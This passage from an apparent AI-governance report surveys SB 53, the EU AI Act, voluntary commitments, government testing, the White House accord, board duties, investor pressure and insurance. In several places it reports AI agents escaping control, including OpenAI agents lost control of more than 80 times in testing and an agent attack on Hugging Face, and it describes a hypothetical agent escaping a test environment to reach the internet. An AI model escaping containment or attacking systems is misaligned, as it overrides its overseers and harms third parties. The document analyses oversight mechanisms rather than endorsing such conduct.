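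OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. SB 53 probably did not require the company to report any of these incidents if nobody was hurt and no agent deceived the company.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, has since told Pho that choosing the narrower one, SB 53, was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

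### Investigations and a lawsuit

An incident that falls outside the reporting rule can still lead to legal trouble. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all material about the intrusion and warned that it might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company for information. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports of a widening federal investigation into OpenAI and other developers.

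Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026. The cover of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its security was too weak. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

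A public nuisance claim allows the state to ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, while SB 53 provides only for fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state could still rely on SB 53 in an unfair-competition claim, because California courts allow such claims to rest on a breach of another law. If the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its published framework, breaking them would violate SB 53 even though the attack itself did not have to be reported.

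The case also shows that written policies can create legal risk. A company that promises constant monitoring and does not provide it gives prosecutors evidence that it misled people. This raises the expected cost of having a policy and not following it well above SB 53's fines, but a cautious lawyer might respond by making the policy vaguer.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it applies regardless of the company's revenue. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to protect the model against cyberattack, and to report serious incidents without undue delay.

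These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, which would be enough to change the decision in the earlier example, though an actual fine could be much smaller.

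Article 55 is brief, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the act, and those that do not sign must show it in some other way. Its Safety and Security chapter is the closest that any of these texts comes to a compulsory checkpoint. A company that signs must:

1. write a framework that states in advance how much risk it will accept
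2. identify and test for the systemic risks of each model
3. decide whether those risks are acceptable, leaving a margin for error
4. go ahead only if they are, and otherwise add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back
5. send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision.

The company must also state who is responsible for managing the risks and give those people enough resources. Following the chapter should produce adoption at level 4, because the regulator receives a record of each decision. However, the company still chooses what counts as acceptable, and most of the evidence is not public.

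Signatories to the code must make a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was injured. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit that description much more easily than it fits the one in California's SB 53.

### Companies that only use AI

Unlike the frontier laws, the EU's AI Act imposes duties on a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants, because it classes hiring as a high-risk use, along with areas such as education and access to credit. The software's provider would have to manage risks throughout the product's life, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The retailer would have to assign competent staff to oversee the software, monitor how it works and keep the logs it generates automatically.

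These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that they start by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until the rules apply, a European retailer that skips its review does not violate the act's high-risk requirements, although data-protection and discrimination law still cover what the software does. In the United States, such duties are mostly local or specific to an industry. New York City, for example, requires a bias audit of some hiring tools.

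American bank supervisors set an older and more demanding standard for internal checks. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the mathematical models banks use to set prices, approve loans and estimate losses. A faulty model could cost a bank a lot of money, so the supervisors asked banks to have each important model validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in its approval.

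Validators were to examine the model's theory and data, compare its predictions with what later happened and keep checking it once it was in use. The guidance called the principle "effective challenge". Reviewers needed the expertise to find a model's faults, an incentive to look for them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. A bank could use a model before validation only in limited cases, with the model's weaknesses made clear and tighter controls around its use.

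SR 11-7 was guidance, so a bank did not break a law merely by departing from it. But examiners regularly inspect banks' risk controls and can criticise weak ones, which gave the guidance much of its force. The frontier laws, by contrast, make a company's framework legally binding, but apart from the Illinois audits they don't provide for anyone to go into the company and check whether its reviewers have any power. A bank can also check a credit model against years of loan records, while an AI developer has no comparable record of catastrophes.

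### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of disclosure-first laws argue that legislators do not yet know which safety measures work. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future regulation without halting the technology's development. If California had written a list of required safety tests into law in 2025, developers might still be running those tests after newer models had made them obsolete.

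*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, adds that companies hold much of the technical expertise. It argues that the state should therefore trust them to design their own risk controls, but give public bodies the means to check what they disclose. Some of the contributors have since joined Anthropic or California's Office of Emergency Services, so they are not all outside observers, but they still consider SB 53 unfinished. They want California to build its capacity for independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

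Critics object that these laws let companies set their own standards. According to an analysis written for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. A developer could set its thresholds so high that no model ever reaches them, publish them, and still comply.

Supporters can answer that publishing frameworks lets researchers, customers and journalists criticise weak ones, and that legislators can later require the best practices they find. That answer depends on the state receiving good evidence, and SB 53 has a poor record of providing it. The law did not require a report of the most prominent loss of control so far, and the attorney general had to use subpoenas to seek information that a broader reporting rule might have supplied.

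The narrow whistleblower rules make this problem worse. When outsiders cannot inspect a company, employees are often the only people who can tell the state that it is not following its framework, yet SB 53 reserves its strongest protections for staff who work on catastrophic risk. Extending those protections to every employee would bring in some mistaken or trivial reports, which investigators would have to spend time sorting through. That seems a minor drawback, because companies could still design their own safety measures but would find it harder to ignore them in secret.

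## Voluntary agreements, government testing and industry standards

The state laws on frontier AI have no federal counterpart. The federal government has relied instead on agreements that a company can break without paying a fine, and standards bodies publish voluntary guidance.

In the earlier calculation, a fine was only one of the things that could lead a company to run a checkpoint, so without a fine, something else in the calculation has to change. A government test may show that a failure is more likely than the company thought. A published standard can make a review cheaper to set up. If every rival also agrees to wait, the company loses less by waiting.

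### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and eight more joined that September. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish what their models could and could not do. The administration presented the commitments as a stopgap until formal regulation, according to Longterm Wiki. They did not specify who should read the red team's findings or which findings should delay a release, so a company could find a problem in testing and release the model anyway. Researchers later found that the companies had kept their promises unevenly.

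The commitments that 16 developers signed in Seoul in May 2024 dealt more directly with release decisions. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds, and to give the people responsible named roles and enough resources.

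A company that kept all of these promises would have a real checkpoint. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the text did not make anyone responsible for checking compliance. The deadline seems to have had some effect, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the days before the Paris summit. No government punished the signatories that missed the deadline.

### Government testing before release

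The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements to the companies.

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Observers expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI development, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated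 its two older agreements.

Developers may give CAISI versions of a model with its safeguards weakened or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can then see what the model could do for a criminal who got past its refusals, whereas testing the finished product shows how hard those refusals are to get past.

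In June Trump signed an executive order that created a second route, limited to models that are unusually good at hacking. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before Americans can buy them, as Tech Policy Press recalls. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules that out. Its process has three steps:

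1. The government measures a model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers have it.

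Every step is voluntary for the developer. A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Officials finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it covers tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies either, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*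 (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The secrecy leaves even basic points unclear, including how early the government would get access to a model. The order allows access for "up to" 30 days before a model goes to other partners, while SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that companies would provide access "at least" 30 days before public release. A company that gave the government two days would meet the order's terms but not the ones SiliconANGLE reported.

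The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies to obtain the rules (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In September, the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

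### What a company learns, and whether a test can stop a release

Government testers may have secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that a company's staff aren't allowed to see. Under the 2024 agreements, the institute planned to use that information to suggest ways to make models safer. The June order contains a weaker commitment, under which the government will share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A company could learn that its model is a covered frontier model without learning which classified test led to that decision.

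Even a limited answer from a government test could change a release decision. In the earlier example, the checkpoint saved the company $10 million when the chance of a serious failure was 1%. If a test persuaded the company that the chance was 5%, the checkpoint would save it $50 million. That is more than the $42 million cost of the checkpoint and the delay, so the company would have reason to wait even without a fine. A reassuring result would make it more willing to release the system.

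However, no test result can legally block a release, even a finding by the NSA that a model could break into hospital networks. The testing agreements provide for evaluation and research, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release.

A company could give the government's tests more force through a policy that forbids release until its safety officer has read the findings and answered them in writing. This would make the outside advice part of a checkpoint. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. A company that learns of the wait a week before launch could lose several weeks of sales, but it would lose little if it had planned to run its own tests during that time.

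If a company released a model despite a government warning and someone was hurt, the warning might also help to show in court that the company knew of the danger. But the public may never see the warning, because the test results are classified and the order provides for nondisclosure terms.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text that calls for four layers of protection:

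- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and attempts to enter other computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

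Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and reaches the internet. The first layer of defense is the software that should detect the escape and cut the connection. The internal team might stage an escape to test the alarm, and later check that engineers have closed any gaps. The auditor would examine the records of these exercises. If the engineers had closed only half of the gaps, the board committee could order management to close the rest.

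The plan resembles the "effective challenge" that American bank supervisors asked for in 2011, since people who did not build the controls would test them. Its main weakness is that none of the four layers requires anyone's approval before a release, so the reviews would not act as a checkpoint. A company could release a model in October, have its auditor find a serious fault in March, report the fault to the board in April, and still comply with the accord.

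The accord also creates no legal duties or penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open putting the measures into law later.

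A signatory that lied about what it had done could still get into legal trouble. SB 53 bans misleading statements, and consumer-protection laws forbid many false claims. A company that announced an independent audit that never took place could be sued over the announcement, so announcing nothing would be much safer legally.

### The timetable agreed in December

The September text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The dates below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and are listed with the main questions that the published commitments leave open.

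| Deadline | Commitment | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's powers and whom it answers to |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When all the controls must be working |
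| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | What the minimum is, and whether it is the same for every company |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee, which would check whether the company is keeping to the accord | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

The wording is weakest for the board. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Under the same statement, the auditor is to "monitor model safety", whereas under the accord it was to assess the company's controls. Monitoring models means looking for dangerous behaviour, while assessing controls means checking whether the company would have noticed it. A firm hired for one task may not have the staff or access to do the other.

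A company could meet every deadline by the end of January with a new team, a signed contract and some written standards. That would be adoption at level 2, or level 3 if the standards gave someone the power to refuse a release. The first evidence for level 4 would be the auditor's findings, which the companies have not promised to publish. Illinois's audit law requires a public summary.

### Where companies find the contents of a policy

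A team with a few weeks to write minimum standards will probably start from existing ones. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, suits any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risk and how staff should handle it.
- **Map:** describe a system, its purpose and the people it could harm.
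- **Measure:** test the system, with help from people who did not build it.
- **Manage:** act on the results, which includes deciding whether development or deployment should go ahead at all.

The decision at the end is close to a checkpoint, but NIST lets the company choose who makes it and which test results should lead to a refusal. The retailer that wants software to rank job applicants could turn the framework into a four-page form. On it, the retailer would name the head of personnel as responsible, list the groups of applicants whom errors might harm, record the results of a bias test and, at the end, mark "approve" or "reject". In 2024, NIST added a guide to generative AI that covers 12 kinds of risk and suggests more than 200 actions.

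A ready-made form helps the retailer more than it helps a frontier developer. Suppose a review would cost the retailer $20,000 to run and $10,000 in delay, but save only $25,000 on average. The retailer would skip it. If the form halved the cost of running the review, the total would fall to $20,000 and the review would be worth doing. In the frontier example, running the checkpoint accounts for only $2 million of the $42 million cost, so even a free template would not change the decision.

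Voluntary standards can also gain legal weight. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A Texas law that took effect in 2026 gives a defence to some companies that find their own violations through an internal review, if they substantially follow NIST's guidance or a similar framework.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, goes further because companies can pay an independent body to certify that they meet it. A company must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess how its systems could affect people, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. Certifiers read the documents, then visit to check that staff follow them, usually by interviewing people and examining a sample of records.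 The certificate lasts three years, and the certifiers return every year.

A certificate is therefore better evidence than a published policy, and can support a claim to level 4 for the parts of the company that the certifiers examined. But the company chooses which parts they examine and how much risk it will accept, so a certified company can follow its procedures and still approve a dangerous product.

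Neither standard gives much guidance on whether a model could help to build a biological weapon. Frontier developers discuss such questions in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. The forum publishes advice on topics such as capability thresholds, so its members write the advice by which others may later judge them. They have also agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, which may prevent a company from repeating a rival's mistake.

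### The first Hiroshima reports

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has tried to influence companies by asking them to publicly describe their practices. Its Hiroshima AI Process produced a code of conduct in 2023 with 11 recommended actions. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a voluntary questionnaire based on the code, with 39 questions on topics such as risk assessment, security and internal governance.

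By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports, nine of them from Japan and seven from the United States. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied all 24, surveyed 110 people in the field and interviewed some of those involved. They found that answering the questions can help a company internally as well as externally, because staff have to work out who is responsible for what, gather scattered policies and identify gaps. For example, a company asked how it handles AI incidents might discover that its security and legal teams each thought the other was in charge.

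The reports were less useful to outsiders. Most did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned to do. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well it worked. This was partly because many of the questions were only about whether an organisation did something. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices and ten mixed these with details of particular models, so readers could not easily compare them. Bogen and colleagues also found that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny mainly linked to documents they had already published, which may have given readers less detail than a small firm's direct answers.

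The reports are good evidence that 24 organisations made public statements, and often that they have written policies, but weak evidence about checkpoints. The internal benefits are more interesting, but most of the evidence for them comes from organisations that chose to take part and may already have been more interested in governance. Researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested publishing scores for each report, which might push companies to improve, but companies and other stakeholders objected.

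### A proposed testing body for the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models.

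FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and inspects them. It can move faster than a legislature and employs people who know the business, but its power comes from the law. Firms that sell securities to the public must generally belong to it, so a stockbroker who dislikes an inspector's findings cannot resign and carry on trading. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

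An AI body without compulsory membership would lack that power, because a developer whose model failed could ignore the result or leave. Miranda Bogen, one of the researchers behind the Hiroshima study, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the faults they find. A body run by the largest developers could also set tests that smaller rivals cannot afford, and an agreement among competitors to delay their products might break antitrust law. Government supervision would reduce both problems but make the body less voluntary.

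### The arguments for and against voluntary measures

Supporters of voluntary measures can point to their speed. The companies signed the accord less than three months after the Hugging Face attack and agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, while Congress remained deadlocked. Voluntary tests are also easier to update than a statute. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that an earlier set of congressional AI proposals had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology.

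Companies also understand their models better than most officials do, and they may show testers more when the results cannot lead to a fine. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, welcomed the testing framework as a possible way to get clear criteria and timelines for releasing models safely and quickly.

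Critics reply that a company is most likely to drop a promise just when keeping it starts to hurt the business, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord does little about the race because it does not require anyone to wait and does not bind developers that did not sign it.

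The testing framework has similar gaps. クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a column on a Japanese technology site, reports that the framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, so testing before release matters more than it does for a model behind an online service.

Secrecy also weakens the case for voluntary testing. Officials have good reason to hide the test questions, since a published list could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass, but less reason to hide procedures such as how long a review lasts and who sees the results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large companies saw the framework while open-source developers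 mostly did not, which gives established firms an advantage.

Some of these measures may become a first stage of regulation. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the June order creates a lasting system for reviewing models before release, even though companies may decline to use it. A later president or Congress could quickly make the same review compulsory. But companies and politicians who oppose new laws can cite the accord as proof that none is needed.

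Voluntary measures are most convincing where taking part requires little sacrifice, such as when government testers work alongside a company's staff or a retailer copies a standard form. They are least convincing when a company must decide whether to hold back a finished model while a rival is about to release one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should have evidence they can verify, rather than having to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions. The six signatories could provide some of that evidence without a new law by publishing what they asked their auditors to examine and what the auditors found.

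## Pressure from boards, investors, insurers, customers and courts

Under the White House accord, an independent committee of each company's board would make sure that managers fix safety problems. Company law already gives directors a weaker version of this duty, and shareholders can sue directors who ignore it. Investors, insurers, customers and people harmed by AI can also make a careless safety review expensive, even without a new law.

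Many predictions about these pressures come from firms that sell insurance, certificates or legal advice on AI, and these firms have an interest in making the pressure sound strong. There are fewer cases in which a company demonstrably changed its practice.

### Directors' duty to look for danger

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. In 1996, in a case about the health-care company Caremark, a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board. Under later rulings, shareholders can win a lawsuit over this duty by showing either that the directors set up no reporting system at all, or that they had one and deliberately ignored its warnings.

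An AI developer's directors would be at risk under the first test if nobody ever reported to them on model safety, and under the second if they read several memos about agents escaping from test environments and knowingly did nothing.

These cases are hard to win. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, so directors who set up a mediocre system or made a poor decision are usually not liable. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company. Before the case can proceed, they generally have to show that the directors are too compromised to decide whether the company should sue.

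Some claims about deadly products have got further. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a case to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for hearing about contamination. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. They settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to change how it handles safety by adding a director with safety experience and appointing an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

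Safety is at least as central to a frontier developer as clean equipment is to an ice-cream maker. But Delaware judges have been more willing to blame directors for letting a company break the law than for misjudging a business risk. SB 53 may therefore strengthen future claims, because a large developer that breaks its own safety framework now breaks the law, and directors who ignore reports of skipped approvals would be ignoring illegal conduct. SpaceX is a Texas company, so its directors are subject to Texas law rather than Delaware law.

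Directors also have to understand the reports they receive. Among companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed firms, the share of directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to only 2.7% in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). The share with cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27% over the same period.

### Boards that can hold back a model

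OpenAI's board has the clearest power to delay a release. When the company reorganised its for-profit business in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI agreed to in return. A Safety and Security Committee of the controlling nonprofit's board can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

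On safety and security, directors of OpenAI's for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to run a checkpoint, the directors should therefore ignore the $40 million that the company would lose through delay. They would compare the $50 million of expected harm to society with the $2 million cost of the review and whatever the public would lose by waiting.

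The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony. The testimony is good evidence of adoption at level 5, a record that a checkpoint changed or stopped something, because Kolter gave it in court and knew of the delays first-hand. But the group found no public details of which models the committee delayed or why.

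Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee can oversee OpenAI effectively. Its members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the for-profit company's board. The conditions published in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who served only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named the second by September 2026, with about a month left. Two directors who had joined both boards also ran companies that were OpenAI customers, and customers may want new models released quickly.

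Anthropic's board has a narrower role and must approve only risk reports that rely heavily on the danger from rivals' models. Google's and Meta's published frameworks leave release decisions to managers and internal review groups. Their boards keep the usual power to overrule management, but nobody has to consult them before a release.

### What investors learn and what they can demand

Companies listed on an American stock exchange must describe their main risks in an annual filing. By 2025, 83% of S&P 500 companies listed AI among these risks, up from 12% in 2023, according to PR Newswire. The Conference Board, a business research group, found 72% in an earlier count of filings available by mid-August 2025. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates these filings, has no specific rules on AI disclosure, according to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk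 Reporting* (2026), so companies have wide freedom in what they write.

The 83% figure is weak evidence of adoption. A retailer can warn shareholders that biased hiring software might lead to lawsuits without checking its own software. Companies also have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, since investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. Fowler (2026), in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, calls AI governance a material risk for investors, but presents evidence about what companies disclose and does not identify a policy that investors changed.

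Shareholders can make requests of a company by putting a proposal to a vote. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, an American federation of trade unions, asked Apple and Netflix to publish reports on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines they had adopted. The proposals won about 37% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix, which is high for a proposal that management opposes. Even a majority would not have bound either company, and the AFL-CIO did not ask for a reviewer who could stop a product. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so a shareholder proposal cannot pass without his support.

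A company must give investors a prospectus when it first sells shares to the public. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots and said it was unclear which laws applied to the harm they might cause. It added that autonomous capabilities could increase the potential for harm, because errors, misalignment or security exploits "may result in real-world consequences", as Duball reports. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* similarly described rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as agents gain access to real systems.

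Anthropic had talked about such dangers for years, but The State of AI, a news site, points out that a prospectus carries legal liability. Buyers in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Once the shares trade publicly, investors can also bring a fraud claim over other public statements, including a safety policy. They must show intent or recklessness, but they don't each have to prove that they read the policy, because courts presume that the share price reflects public information.

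Suppose a listed developer falsely says that an independent committee approves every release. When the truth comes out, the share price falls by $10, and investors who bought 200 million shares in the meantime sue for $2 billion. Companies usually settle such claims for a small fraction of the amount. If this one paid 5%, or $100 million, and had a one-in-five chance of being caught, its expected cost would be $20 million. That is far more than it could expect to pay under SB 53, but less than the $32 million that the company in the earlier example would save by ignoring its own policy.

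Alphabet paid $350 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit that accused it of describing a risk as hypothetical after it had happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data from users of its social network, Google+, but Alphabet kept warning investors about such problems only in general terms. The settlement came after an appeals court revived the lawsuit in 2021. An AI developer might face the same kind of claim if it warned that its agents "could" escape when it knew that they already had.

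This pressure improves the accuracy of safety statements more reliably than it improves safety. Courts usually treat a phrase such as "safety is our priority" as too vague to mislead anyone, which gives listed companies another reason to promise less. A stock-market listing does not rule out an expensive pause, although public shareholders might be expected to resist delays. Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026, the same month its shares began trading.

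### When insurance makes a company safer

A company that buys liability insurance passes part of its possible losses to the insurer, which gives the insurer a reason to care about the company's safety checks. The insurer can refuse to cover a careless company, charge it more, or require certain controls.

Some insurers have chosen to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, has offered optional clauses that insurers can add to general business liability policies to exclude harm caused by generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, and it applies to almost any use of AI.

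An exclusion leaves the company to bear the loss, which gives it more reason to review its AI systems. But the insurer no longer has a reason to check how well the company does so. The exclusion also has little effect, at least until somebody sues, on a retailer that overlooks it in a renewal document.

Other firms sell insurance specifically for AI, and a company that wants it has to let someone test its system first. Armilla, which works with underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market in London, assesses a model before insuring it and covers losses if the model later performs much worse. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and combines insurance with audits against that standard.

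Firms that sell AI insurance predict that it will make AI safer, as insurance helped reduce the harm from fires and car crashes. They may be right, but they have an interest in saying so, and a launch announcement is not evidence that any customer changed its review process. The best comparison is probably cybersecurity. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began requiring customers to protect their accounts with multi-factor login. This was a specific control that insurers could check, and they had seen what happened without it.

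The premium also has to depend on the controls. The retailer with a 2% chance of a $5 million discrimination claim over its hiring software has an expected loss of $100,000, and a review that costs $30,000, including the delay, would halve it. If an insurer covers the whole loss for $120,000 whether or not the retailer runs the review, the retailer has no financial reason to run it, because the insurer gets the $50,000 benefit. If the insurer instead takes $40,000 off the premium for proof of a review, the retailer and the insurer each gain $10,000 when the retailer runs it.

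To set that discount, the insurer needs to know how much a review reduces claims. Insurers have records of millions of car crashes but few of AI failures, which companies often keep private. One faulty model could also cause claims at thousands of businesses on the same day, whereas car crashes mostly happen independently.

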